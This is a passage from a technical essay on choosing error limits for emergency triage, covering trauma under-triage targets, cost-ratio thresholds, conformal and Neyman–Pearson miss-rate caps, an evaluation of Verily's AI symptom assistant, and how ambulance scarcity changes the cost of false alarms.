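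The American College of Surgeons words its limits more loosely than most citations of them do. Its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sets a goal of under 5% for under-triage, but adds that the acceptable level depends on who counts as needing a trauma centre. If a region counts only patients who went to an ordinary hospital and died of potentially preventable causes, the target is 1% or less. If it counts everyone with an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more who went to an ordinary hospital, the rate "could be as high as 5 percent". Hospitals calculate this score after diagnosis, from the three worst-injured parts of the body. For over-triage, the manual says only that "most agree" on 25 to 35%.

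Later papers report these figures differently. *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2006 edition accepted 25–50% over-triage and that the College narrowed the range in 2014. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the narrower range to the 2006 edition. The guideline *Triage of the Trauma Patient* from EAST, an American association of trauma surgeons, gives 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage.

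Other papers change what the College's limit on false alarms measures, as well as the number. *The Trade-Offs in Field Trauma Triage*, by Newgard, Hsia and colleagues, gives the national benchmark as at least 95% sensitivity and at least 50% specificity. *Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* (2016), another study led by Newgard, raises the specificity to 65%. The College divides the false alarms by all patients taken to the trauma centre, which gives a false discovery rate, whereas a minimum specificity limits the false-alarm rate.

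The difference is large when serious injuries are rare. In *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines*, a US study of 53,487 injured patients, 3.1% had a score of 16 or more. At that rate, 310 of every 10,000 patients would be seriously injured, and crews with 95% sensitivity would catch about 295 of them. A false discovery rate of 35% would then allow about 160 false alarms, while a specificity of 65% would allow about 3,400. The College suggests using a broader definition of major trauma when measuring over-triage, including anyone who spends more than 48 hours in hospital, which would narrow the gap.

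The 2014 manual uses two definitions of under-triage. Its wording on the choice of hospital fits a miss rate. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues read it that way in *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (2022), which revised the US triage criteria. They define under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients whom crews take to non-trauma hospitals. On the same page as the 5% figure, however, the manual prints a formula called the Matrix Method, which hospitals use to check whether they summoned the full trauma team for the right patients. The formula divides the number of missed patients by the number of all patients who did not get the full team, so it gives a false omission rate. Davis and colleagues applied it to 7,031 patients in Fresno, California, and got 24%. The same counts give a miss rate of 55%.

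When few patients are seriously injured, the 5% target is easy to meet if it is treated as a false omission rate, as with the coin-tossing service in the previous section.

The American College of Surgeons replaced the 2014 edition of *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* with a 2022 edition, whose standard on performance improvement requires trauma centres to review their over- and under-triage rates but sets no figure for either. The College released another edition in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027.

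### Whether 5% is worth reaching

Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults treated at the highest-level trauma centres were 20% less likely to die in hospital, and 25% less likely to die within a year, than those treated elsewhere. That supports catching more of these patients, but it does not show why the limit should be 5% rather than 2% or 15%. Davis and colleagues looked for studies validating the College's ranges and found none.

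Ambulance crews also fall far short of the target. The US triage criteria identified 66% of seriously injured patients in the prospective validation study. The English *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (2026) found a similar sensitivity of 70%, but only 26% for the Dutch triage protocol.

The 2016 cost-effectiveness study estimated the costs and benefits of meeting that target. It used records of 79,937 injured adults in six regions of the western United States to model survival, quality of life and costs under three approaches to triage. Health economists measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The study treated a cost below $100,000 per QALY as good value.

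| Approach | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate sensitivity | 71.2% | 66.5% | (comparison) |
| Practice at the time | 87.2% | 64.0% | $88,000 |
| High sensitivity | 98.6% | 17.1% | $1,317,333 |

In one year across the six regions, the high-sensitivity approach would save 3.7 more lives than existing practice and cost $8.78 million more, or about $2.4 million per life saved. Switching from existing practice to moderate sensitivity would result in 5.2 more deaths and save about $780,000, or roughly $150,000 for each life lost. By the study's own standard, existing practice was worth the money but the high-sensitivity approach was not.

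The high-sensitivity approach goes beyond the 95% target, though, and falls far short of 65% specificity. The last few missed patients are usually the most expensive to find, so stopping at 95% might have cost much less per QALY. False alarms also have different consequences in the two settings. In this study, a false alarm mainly means paying to treat a minor injury at an expensive hospital, whereas a dispatcher's false alarm can take an ambulance away from another caller.

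Research on deaths does not establish 5% as a meaningful limit either. Davis and colleagues cite two studies that found higher mortality among patients who did not go straight to a trauma centre. In one of them, which covered 1,112 patients, their odds of death were 3.8 times as high. These findings suggest that a miss can be deadly, but neither study compares regions with different rates of missed patients.

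A high under-triage rate by the Matrix Method can also look worse than it is, as the Fresno data suggest. Of the seriously injured patients who did not get the full trauma team, 4% died, compared with 32% of those who did. Staff had followed the College's criteria for summoning the team in 99% of cases. Most of the patients who counted as under-triaged under the formula had normal blood pressure and were fully alert, and the hospital judged only three delays to their abdominal surgery unjustified. Dispatch studies have the same problem when they count every patient above a severity grade as a missed emergency. In Vaud, most of the misses were in the mildest grade that counted.

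Meeting the target might also require many more trauma beds. Davis and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study suggesting that trauma centres would need five times their capacity to reach 5%, and a national simulation in which the necessary increase was 51%. In England, *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) describes the best balance between sensitivity and specificity as unknown. The 5% figure is best treated as a convention that trauma surgeons agreed on because they worried more about missed injuries than about cost.

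### Starting CPR when in doubt

Dispatchers follow one rule, on when to coach a caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), that is based on measured harm instead. When a caller reports that someone has collapsed, the dispatcher often has to decide whether to start coaching before anyone can be sure that the heart has stopped. Waiting delays treatment if the patient is in cardiac arrest, but a bystander who starts right away may injure someone who has only fainted by pushing hard on their chest. Researchers can count these injuries.

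White, Rogers and colleagues measured the harm from unneeded CPR in *Dispatcher-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2010), a study from King County, Washington. Dispatchers had begun CPR instructions for 1,700 patients, of whom 762 (45%) were not in cardiac arrest. Bystanders gave chest compressions to 313 of these, and the researchers learned what happened to 247 of them. Twenty-nine had discomfort. Six had injuries that the compressions had probably or possibly caused, mostly fractures, and none had damage to internal organs. With only 247 patients, the true rate of organ damage could still be as high as 1.5%.

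The possible benefit is much larger. In the Dutch study, three-month survival was nine percentage points higher when the dispatcher had recognised the arrest. Part of that gap probably exists because the arrests that are easiest to recognise are also easier to survive. But even a third of it would mean three extra survivors per 100 arrests, whereas unneeded compressions cause about two injuries, mostly broken ribs, per 100 people who receive them. In 2020 the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews evidence for national guidelines, strongly recommended that bystanders start CPR for a presumed arrest without worrying about harming someone who turns out not to be in arrest, although it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

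The conclusion that a false discovery rate of 45% was acceptable followed from a judgement about injuries and survival, so nobody had to decide it in advance. If later studies found worse injuries, dispatchers would know which part of the argument to revise. However, the argument covers only the instructions. It does not justify sending two ambulances to everyone who faints, because that could harm other patients who need those crews, in addition to the risk of broken ribs.

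The same reasoning leads to a much stricter limit for deciding when crews should stop resuscitation, because giving up on a patient who could have survived is a far worse mistake than bruising someone's chest with unneeded compressions. Magnusson and colleagues note that researchers testing rules for this decision have accepted misclassification rates below 1%.

### Verily's limits for a language model

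In August 2026 the health-technology company Verily published a test of an AI tool against limits the company had set beforehand. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Verily's Personal Health Assistant, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The chatbot asks people about their symptoms and advises them to seek immediate care, arrange a non-urgent appointment or look after themselves at home. It does not answer emergency calls, but it too has to judge from a conversation alone how urgently someone needs care.

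The researchers generated 800 fictional patients using a published handbook of telephone triage for nurses, and kept 772 after removing duplicates and two patients under 18. A patient simulator played each patient in a conversation with the assistant and gave details only when asked. Five doctors read each case and its conversation without seeing the assistant's advice. Their most common answer became the reference standard, and ties generally went to the more urgent option.

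| Error | Limit | Errors | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case given a lower level of care | under 5% | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% |
| Non-urgent case told to use self-care | under 15% | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% |
| Non-urgent or self-care case given a higher level of care | under 30% | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% |

The assistant did not meet the first two limits but met the third. Verily had set the limits before the analysis, so it could not relax them after seeing the results.

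The limits had weaker foundations. Patwardhan and colleagues found no consensus for this kind of tool, so they drew figures from related guidance and studies. They took the 5% partly from the Irish evidence review by Burns and colleagues, which cites the College's trauma guidance. That figure was meant for choosing a hospital after examining an injured patient, but they applied it to a chatbot whose most common test cases were headaches, dizziness and other neurological complaints. Verily did, however, apply it as a miss rate, which is the stricter of its two meanings.

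The results also depend heavily on cases where the doctors disagreed. The assistant missed three of the 312 urgent cases that all five doctors called urgent, or 1.0%, with an upper confidence bound of 2.8%. It missed 25 of the 94 urgent cases on which they disagreed, or 27%. Testing only on the clear-cut cases would have made the assistant look safe by a wide margin. Verily was right to include the disputed cases, because a case can be dangerous even when doctors disagree about its urgency.

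The over-triage rate was 11%, far enough below its limit that Verily could make the assistant considerably more cautious and still comply. In only 17 of the 40 over-triaged cases did the assistant unnecessarily advise immediate care. In the other 23, it suggested an appointment to someone who could have stayed at home. The study tested only one configuration, so it does not show how many of the 28 missed urgent cases a more cautious version would catch.

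These results come from a test on invented patients and may overstate how well the assistant would perform with real users. The assistant received a detailed medical history for every patient, including a visit to a doctor in the previous year, which many real users would not have.

### Whether the limit binds the estimate or its upper bound

A miss rate from a test is an estimate, so a centre setting a limit has to decide how to treat the uncertainty. It could require the estimate itself to be below 5%. Verily was stricter and required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below the limit. With 406 urgent cases, the first rule allows up to 20 misses and the second only 11, or 2.7%.

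With 28 misses, the assistant fails under either rule. A better system could pass under one and fail under the other. The next table shows how often a system with a given true miss rate would pass a test with 406 urgent cases.

| True miss rate | Passes if the estimate must be below 5% | Passes if the upper bound must be below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% | 88% |
| 3% | 99% | 44% |
| 4% | 86% | 11% |
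| 5% | 53% | 2% |
| 6% | 21% | under 1% |

Under the first rule, a system with a true miss rate of 6% would pass about one time in five. Under the second, it would almost never pass, but a system with a true miss rate of 3% would fail more than half the time. With a larger test of about 850 urgent cases, the 3% system would pass the second rule about 80% of the time. Verily had about a 71% chance of meeting all three limits with its planned sample, assuming the assistant performed as well as the planners expected.

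For a new AI system, the upper bound is the better choice because a developer can otherwise benefit from testing too little. A system that misses 10% of emergencies has a 12% chance of catching all 20 in a 20-emergency test, which would give it a measured miss rate of zero. If the upper bound has to meet the limit, the test must include at least 72 emergencies for the system to pass, even with no misses.

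A system can fail that rule even if its true miss rate is within the limit. The confidence interval for the assistant's urgent misses starts at 4.6%, so the true rate could be just under 5%. Failing the rule is reason enough not to release a new product, but weak grounds for shutting down a service that patients already rely on. A centre monitoring an existing service could investigate whenever the estimate exceeds the limit and suspend the system once the whole interval lies above it.

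Neither rule corrects for a badly chosen limit. Whether the limit applies to the estimate or the upper bound, the assistant's result fails at 5% and would pass at 10%.

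## Turning the costs of the two errors into a decision threshold

A service can start from the harm each error does instead of borrowing a limit such as 5%. It needs one number, the ratio of the two harms, called its cost ratio R. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, then gives the threshold.

Suppose a call has probability p of being an emergency, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and a missed emergency does R units.

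- An urgent response is a mistake only if the call is not an emergency, so its expected cost is 1 − p.
- A lower response is a mistake only if the call is an emergency, so its expected cost is p × R.

The urgent response is the better choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p. Rearranging gives the rule:

respond urgently when p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language models that triage patients. This 5% is the probability that one particular call is an emergency, so it is unrelated to the 5% limit on under-triage, which applies to the share of emergencies that a service misses.

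The cost of a miss is the extra harm to the patient from a slower response. If an urgent ambulance would not have helped, the cost is zero, however ill the patient was. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate this with a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented one heart attack in five, a 5% risk would be enough. In the same way, a service should use a lower threshold for cardiac arrest, where minutes matter, than for a broken wrist.

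The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a system's estimates by ten would not change its ranking of patients. But a patient with a 40% risk would then appear to have a 4% risk and, at R = 20, would fall below the threshold. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a centre may have to find the right threshold by testing several on calls that experts have already reviewed.

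### One centre with two settings

An invented call centre receives 100,000 calls a year, of which 1,000 are emergencies. Its software has two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 95% |
| Specificity | 97% | 90% |
| Emergencies caught | 850 | 950 |
| Missed emergencies | 150 | 50 |
| False alarms | 2,970 | 9,900 |

Switching from A to B catches 100 more emergencies but also raises 6,930 more false alarms, or about 69 for each extra emergency caught. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 69 times as bad as a false alarm.

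The threshold rule gives the same answer. B sends an urgent response to 7,030 calls that A would not, and 100 of them, or 1.4%, are emergencies. At R = 69, the threshold is also 1.4%.

Checking only the average can make B look better than it is. Of B's 10,850 urgent responses, 8.8% go to emergencies, well above the 5% threshold for R = 20. But that average includes 3,820 calls to which A would also have sent an urgent response, and 22% of those are emergencies. The decision between A and B depends only on the calls to which B would send an urgent response and A would not.

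### Why the best setting depends on how common emergencies are

Software that scores each call can run at any threshold, and each threshold has its own operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. It runs from the point where no caller gets an urgent response to the point where every caller does.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate rise together along the curve because emergencies and non-emergencies can look alike. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In its example, a pressure between 10 and 40 can come from a healthy or a diseased eye, so any cut-off in that range misclassifies some eyes. Better evidence would reduce the overlap and raise the whole curve.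 Moving the cut-off only exchanges one error for the other, as the Quebec committee did when it made its rules more cautious.

The curve usually gets flatter as it rises, because a service that lowers its threshold takes in the likeliest emergencies first. The best point is where the slope has fallen to

(1 − P) ÷ (P × R)

where P is the share of calls that are emergencies. For the invented centre at R = 20, this comes to about 5. Each extra percentage point on the false-alarm rate must therefore add about five points of sensitivity. Going from A to B adds only 1.4 points of sensitivity for each point.

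Now suppose 10% of the calls are emergencies instead of 1%, and the two settings keep the same sensitivity and specificity. B would catch 1,000 more emergencies than A and raise 6,300 more false alarms, or about six for each extra emergency caught. If a miss is still judged to be as bad as before (R = 20), B would now be the better setting.

When emergencies are more common, the probability threshold is still 5%, but calls reach it on weaker evidence. If 1% of calls are emergencies, the caller's answers must be about five times as common among emergencies as among other calls. If 10% are emergencies, answers that are half as common among emergencies as among other calls are enough. A company that tunes an AI agent on 911 calls should therefore not keep the same setting when it sells the agent for a non-emergency line.

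Some researchers avoid naming a ratio by choosing the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which maximises Youden's index. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this method has a built-in ratio, which depends on how common the condition is. The ratio is 99 for the invented centre and 9 for the line with 10% emergencies.

Some settings are never the best, whatever the ratio. Suppose a third setting had 88% sensitivity and 93% specificity. The centre would do better on both measures by using A for a random half of its calls and B for the rest, which would give 90% sensitivity and 93.5% specificity. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives the general result that only points on the outer edge of all the available settings can be optimal.

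### Net benefit

The ratio of 69 is enough to choose between A and B, but it does not show whether either is worth using. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare any number of options by converting false alarms into the same unit as emergencies caught:

net benefit = (emergencies caught − false alarms ÷ R) ÷ all calls

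At R = 20, setting A has a net benefit of (850 − 2,970 ÷ 20) ÷ 100,000, or 0.0070, and B has 0.0046. The next table gives the results per 100,000 calls, which are easier to read. Sending nobody an urgent response has a net benefit of zero.

| Cost ratio | Setting A | Setting B | Urgent response to every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | −40 | −8,900 |
| 20 | 702 | 455 | −3,950 |
| 50 | 791 | 752 | −980 |
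| 100 | 820 | 851 | 10 |

At R = 20, setting A is worth as much as catching 702 emergencies with no false alarms. At R = 10, setting B is slightly worse than giving every caller the lower response, despite its 95% sensitivity. Giving every call an urgent response is better than B only if a miss is more than about 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm. All these figures assume that every false alarm does the same harm, but false alarms do more harm when ambulances run short.

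*Prehospital Large-Vessel Occlusion Stroke Detection Scales* compares ways for ambulance crews to decide which patients with a suspected stroke should go straight to a hospital that can remove a large clot from the brain. The best policy depended on how much worse a service considered a missed clot than an unnecessary trip, and no single checklist was best for every service. At thresholds up to 3%, where a missed clot counts as at least 32 times as bad, it was best to take everyone to a hospital that can remove clots. A checklist called RACE was best between 8% and 27%, where a missed clot counts as about 3 to 12 times as bad. Above 40%, it was best to take everyone to the nearest stroke centre.

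### Capping the miss rate instead

A service that cannot agree on a ratio can cap the miss rate and then minimise false alarms under that cap. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. With a cap of 5%, the invented centre must choose B, however much harm its false alarms do.

Nobody knows the software's true miss rate. Choosing the highest threshold at which the software misses no more than 5% of a sample of known emergencies does not reliably keep the true rate within 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried the equivalent on 1,000 simulated data sets, and the true error rate was within the limit only about half the time.

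Their solution starts with emergencies that the developer did not use to build the software. The software scores each one, and the centre sorts the scores. It then chooses the highest threshold at which the risk of a true miss rate above 5% is itself no more than 5%. With 59 emergencies, the threshold must be low enough to catch all of them, because a system that misses 5% of emergencies would still have a 4.8% chance of catching 59 in a row. With fewer than 59, the method cannot give the guarantee at all. (Verily's rule would need 72 because a 95% confidence interval leaves a risk of only 2.5% on each side.)

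*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that gives a weaker guarantee and needs less data. The method adds one imaginary miss to the sample and picks the highest threshold that still keeps the miss rate within the cap. The table compares the two methods for a 5% cap.

| | Neyman–Pearson | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest emergencies needed | 59 | 19 |
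| Misses allowed in a sample of 400 emergencies | 12 | 19 |
| What stays within 5% | the true miss rate, with 95% confidence | the miss rate averaged over many possible samples |
| Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5%, with 400 emergencies | under 5% | about 47% |

A company that sets up software for hundreds of centres, each with its own sample, might reasonably care about the average across them. A single centre has only one sample, so the Neyman–Pearson guarantee suits it better, although it leads to more false alarms.

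Neither method assumes that the software is accurate or its probabilities well calibrated. Poor software can still meet the cap, but only by raising a huge number of false alarms. Both methods do assume that future emergencies will resemble those in the sample. Tong and colleagues require the cases to be independent and drawn from the same distribution, while conformal risk control requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

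Emergency calls can break these assumptions. Twenty calls about one crash are not independent, and a heatwave or an epidemic changes what callers report. If only the mix of calls changes, the centre can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of call that have become more common. This correction fails if the same words now indicate a different level of danger.

Errors in the reference standard also affect the threshold. If some cases labelled as emergencies were actually minor, their low scores pull the threshold down and cause unnecessary false alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) provides a correction for mislabelled cases, which needs information about how often the labels are wrong. Patients who were wrongly kept at home may be missing from the sample, which is more dangerous because the threshold may then be too high and the true miss rate above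 the cap.

Conformal risk control also requires an error rate that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate meets this condition, but the false omission rate does not. Suppose a service has 10 emergencies among 640 low-priority calls and upgrades 100 calls that turn out to be minor. Its false omission rate rises from 1.6% to 1.9%, although it has missed no additional emergencies. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to errors that can increase in this way, if the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable enough.

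A centre can cap the miss rate separately for several groups, such as callers in different languages, by using the lowest threshold that any group needs. Adding a cap on false alarms is harder. If the invented centre wanted to keep both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, A would exceed the limit on misses and B would exceed the limit on false alarms. The centre would need better software or another way to handle doubtful calls.

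### More than two levels of urgency

Most services have more than two responses. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds on one probability, so that a higher probability leads to stronger action. This works when triage concerns a single condition. It works less well when callers may have problems of different severity, because a small chance of cardiac arrest can warrant a stronger response than a large chance of a broken hip.

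The more general method assigns a cost to each combination of response and condition. The unit of cost in this invented example is still one lights-and-siren response to a minor problem.

| Response | Life-threatening | Urgent | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and sirens | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ambulance within an hour | 50 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Advice by phone | 200 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose two callers each have a 90% chance of a minor problem. The first has a 2% chance of a life-threatening problem and an 8% chance of an urgent one. For this caller, sending an ambulance with lights and sirens has an expected cost of 0.94, compared with 1.36 for an ambulance within an hour and 4.8 for advice. The second caller has a 0.2% chance of a life-threatening problem and a 9.8% chance of an urgent one, so an ambulance within an hour has the lowest expected cost, at 0.46. A system that estimated only the chance of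 a minor problem would give both callers the same response.

Caps also work with several urgency levels. Tong and colleagues describe a three-class version in which the user caps the error for the most serious class and then for the next. A service might cap the error at 1% for life-threatening calls and 10% for urgent ones. However, the 1% cap would need at least 299 life-threatening calls in the sample, compared with 59 for a 5% cap, and life-threatening calls are usually the rarest.

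### Asking another question or passing the call on

When a call is doubtful, the software can ask another question or pass the call to a person instead of choosing a response immediately. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, do nothing or order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, and testing is worthwhile only between them.

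Suppose R is 20, and passing a call to a nurse costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. The nurse recognises 90% of the emergencies among these calls and correctly gives 80% of the others a lower response. Passing on a call with probability p then has an expected cost of

0.1 + (p × 0.1 × 20) + ((1 − p) × 0.2)

The expected cost of having a nurse review a call combines the nurse's time, the emergencies the nurse misses, and the nurse's false alarms. Given how this compares with the expected costs of deciding immediately, the nurse should take calls with between a 1.6% and 25% probability of being an emergency. If passing on a call cost half as much as a false alarm, the range would shrink to between about 4% and 11%. It would disappear if passing on a call cost more than two-thirds as much as a false alarm.

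The calculation leaves out the harm of delay. For a possible cardiac arrest, that harm can outweigh the benefit of anything the nurse might learn, so the service should send the ambulance first and keep questioning the caller while it is on the way.

At the invented centre, the software could send an urgent response to the 3,820 calls that setting A flags and pass the 7,030 that only setting B flags to nurses. With the same accuracy, the nurses would catch 90 of the 100 emergencies among the calls passed to them and raise 1,386 false alarms. The centre would then miss 60 emergencies and raise 4,356 false alarms overall. When the nurses' time is included, this arrangement is better than either setting alone for any cost ratio between about 23 and 484.

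That result depends heavily on the nurses' accuracy. If their sensitivity were 30% and their false-alarm rate 15%, as for the calls with a nurse in the Swedish study, the range of ratios for which they help would shrink to between 58 and 74. A centre therefore has to measure the nurses' accuracy on the calls that the software passes on.

The total should also include errors made after the handover. *ConfTriage* (2026) gives a limit on the combined error of a language model and the specialist model that receives its uncertain lung-nodule cases. A supplier that reported only the cases its language model kept could improve its reported results by passing on every difficult case. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a related method that caps the false discovery rate among patients selected for immediate action. In a call centre, that would limit the share of urgent responses that go to non-emergencies,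 but it would not limit missed emergencies among the other callers.

### Whether lives and ambulance hours can share a scale

Many people object to using a cost ratio at all, because they think no number of crew hours can equal a life. A miss can result in a death, while a false alarm takes up about an hour of a crew's time. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that decision makers in health care are often unaware of their ratio, or unable or reluctant to reveal it.

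The standard reply is that a service cannot avoid having a cost ratio. Smits points out that choosing a cut-off means accepting some cost ratio, unless no ratio would make that cut-off the best choice. If the invented centre uses A when B is available, it acts as if a miss were less than 69 times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues infer such ratios from the decisions of language models that had not been given one.

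The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but the people in charge may not accept the ratio. They may have chosen the cut-off without knowing the ratio it implied. They may also have a separate reason for a cap, such as a public promise that 95% of emergencies will get an urgent response. Keeping that promise could mean accepting 69 false alarms per extra emergency caught on one phone line and six on another.

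The objection also overstates the contrast between the two errors. Most missed emergencies do not end in a death that a faster ambulance would have prevented. If 2% of them did at the invented centre, B would save two lives a year but cause 6,930 more false alarms. False alarms can also lead to deaths, because a crew responding to one cannot go to the next cardiac arrest. A service can at least try to estimate the risk of death from each error.

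The service does not need an exact ratio. If everyone involved puts it between 10 and 50, A is better than B whoever is right. This is why Vickers and colleagues recommend checking a range of reasonable ratios. If the range runs from 40 to 100, the calculation cannot settle the choice, but it does show that the disagreement is about the ratio.

Comparing implied ratios can also save lives without anyone deciding how many false alarms a life is worth. Suppose a service gives falls a less urgent response, although an urgent one would catch one more emergency for every 20 false alarms. It gives back pain an urgent response, which catches one emergency for every 300. If the service downgraded enough back-pain calls to avoid 300 false alarms, it would miss one more emergency, but it could use those crews to catch 15 more among the falls. If the emergencies are equally serious, even someone who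 refuses to weigh lives against ambulance hours can accept that exchange, because the number of false alarms stays the same.

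## What a false alarm costs when ambulances are scarce

The threshold rule, 1 ÷ (1 + R), assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. Sending an unnecessary ambulance at four in the morning, when most crews are idle, may do little more than wake the crew, but on a busy evening it can leave the next caller without one.

### A town with one ambulance

Suppose a town has one ambulance, which answers calls in the order they arrive. The gaps between calls and the lengths of jobs both vary at random, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Utilisation, u, is the share of the time that the ambulance is busy. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, then gives a simple formula for the average wait, measured in average job lengths:

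mean wait = u ÷ (1 − u)

One more job makes other callers wait longer too. Their extra waiting, added together, comes to u ÷ (1 − u)².

| Utilisation | Mean wait (job lengths) | Extra waiting that one more job causes others (job lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |

If each job takes an hour, an unnecessary one adds about 8 hours in total to other callers' waits when the ambulance is busy 70% of the time, and about 90 hours when it is busy 90% of the time. If waiting were the only harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss stayed the same, a service that chose R = 20 at 70% utilisation would need to lower R to about 1.7 at 90%. This would raise its decision threshold from 5% to 37%.

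Real services share calls among several ambulances, which shortens the waits. With five ambulances, the mean waits at the same three levels are 0.25, 0.55 and 1.5 job lengths. The wait at 90% is still six times the wait at 70%.

### How false alarms delay real emergencies

Those figures apply when the alternative to an ambulance is advice over the phone. Often the caller would have been sent an ambulance later anyway, so a false alarm adds no work but changes which callers get one first.

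In the opening example, 100 of 1,000 calls were emergencies. The service caught 90 of them with 270 false alarms, or 95 with 450 at a lower threshold. Suppose it has one ambulance, which is busy 80% of the time and finishes each job before starting another. Every caller eventually gets the ambulance, but urgent calls go first. The mean wait for an urgent call is then u ÷ (1 − a), where u is the share of time the ambulance is busy (0.8 here) and a is the share of its total time spent on urgent calls. The mean wait for other calls is the urgent wait divided by 1 − u.

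| Mean wait in job lengths | 90 caught, 270 false alarms | 95 caught, 450 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Calls given an urgent response | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| Calls given a lower response | 5.62 | 7.09 |
| All calls | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| All 100 emergencies | 1.57 | 1.70 |

The lower threshold halves the number of missed emergencies, but the average emergency waits 8% longer. Five patients move to the front group and each wait about four job lengths less. The 90 patients who were already in that group each wait 0.3 job lengths longer, because 180 more people with minor problems are now in it. The five emergencies that the service still misses also wait longer. A service that counted only missed emergencies would record this as an improvement, and might blame slow crews for the late arrivals.

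Above about 91% utilisation, the lower threshold gives emergencies the shorter average wait, because the queue for everyone else has become so long. At 95%, the average emergency waits 3.84 job lengths with the lower threshold and 4.19 with the higher one. A busy service therefore should not always be less cautious. A heavier workload makes both missed emergencies and false alarms more harmful, and which harm grows faster depends on what happens to callers who get the lower response.

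These averages also count every minute equally, no matter who is waiting. A service would need to weight the minutes by the patient's condition before using such a calculation to set a threshold.

### Crew time and crashes

*A predictive ambulance dispatch algorithm*, a paper on calls about car crashes, lists two harms from using lights and sirens unnecessarily. Time-critical patients may find no ambulance available, and the ambulance may crash on the way.

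The first harm depends on how long each response occupies a crew. Park and Lee (2019), in *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors*, simulated a district of Seoul using averages of 22 minutes with the patient and 15 minutes at the hospital, or 37 minutes excluding driving. At that rate, the 12,333 false alarms in Vaud would have taken up about 7,600 crew hours in a year. But Vaud would have sent those patients an ambulance anyway, only without the siren, so over-triage added few of those hours. It would add nearly all of them in a service that gives low-priority callers advice over the phone instead.

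The crash risk comes from the siren run itself, so it applies even if the patient would have got an ambulance later, and it probably depends less on how many other crews are free. A service can estimate it by comparing crashes per run with and without sirens on similar roads. If sirens caused one extra crash in every 100,000 runs, for example, Vaud's false alarms would cause about one every eight years. Each crash can injure the crew and other road users, and it takes an ambulance out of service.

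### Choosing which ambulance to send

A service with several ambulances can limit the damage from false alarms by choosing carefully which one to send. The usual rule is to send the nearest free ambulance. *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (2016) showed that other rules can significantly reduce the share of late arrivals. In *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors*, McLay and Mayorga (2013) studied which ambulance to send when dispatchers sometimes misjudge how urgent a call is.

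The model is a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions that affect which choices will be available later. Patients call one at a time. When deciding which ambulance to send, the dispatcher knows the patient's location and apparent priority, but not the true priority. The best policy covers the most truly high-risk patients over the long run. A patient usually counts as covered if an ambulance arrives within a set time, such as nine minutes.

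In this model, the harm from a false alarm is how much it lowers the chance of reaching later high-risk patients in time. That harm is close to zero if another ambulance is parked nearby, and large if the false alarm ties up the last ambulance in a busy district.

Suppose one ambulance is in the town centre and another is 12 minutes away, and someone in the centre calls about a twisted ankle. Sending the nearer ambulance would leave the centre without one if someone else there had a cardiac arrest. A twisted ankle can wait, so the farther ambulance is the better choice. But if the caller fell because of a stroke, the nearer one should go.

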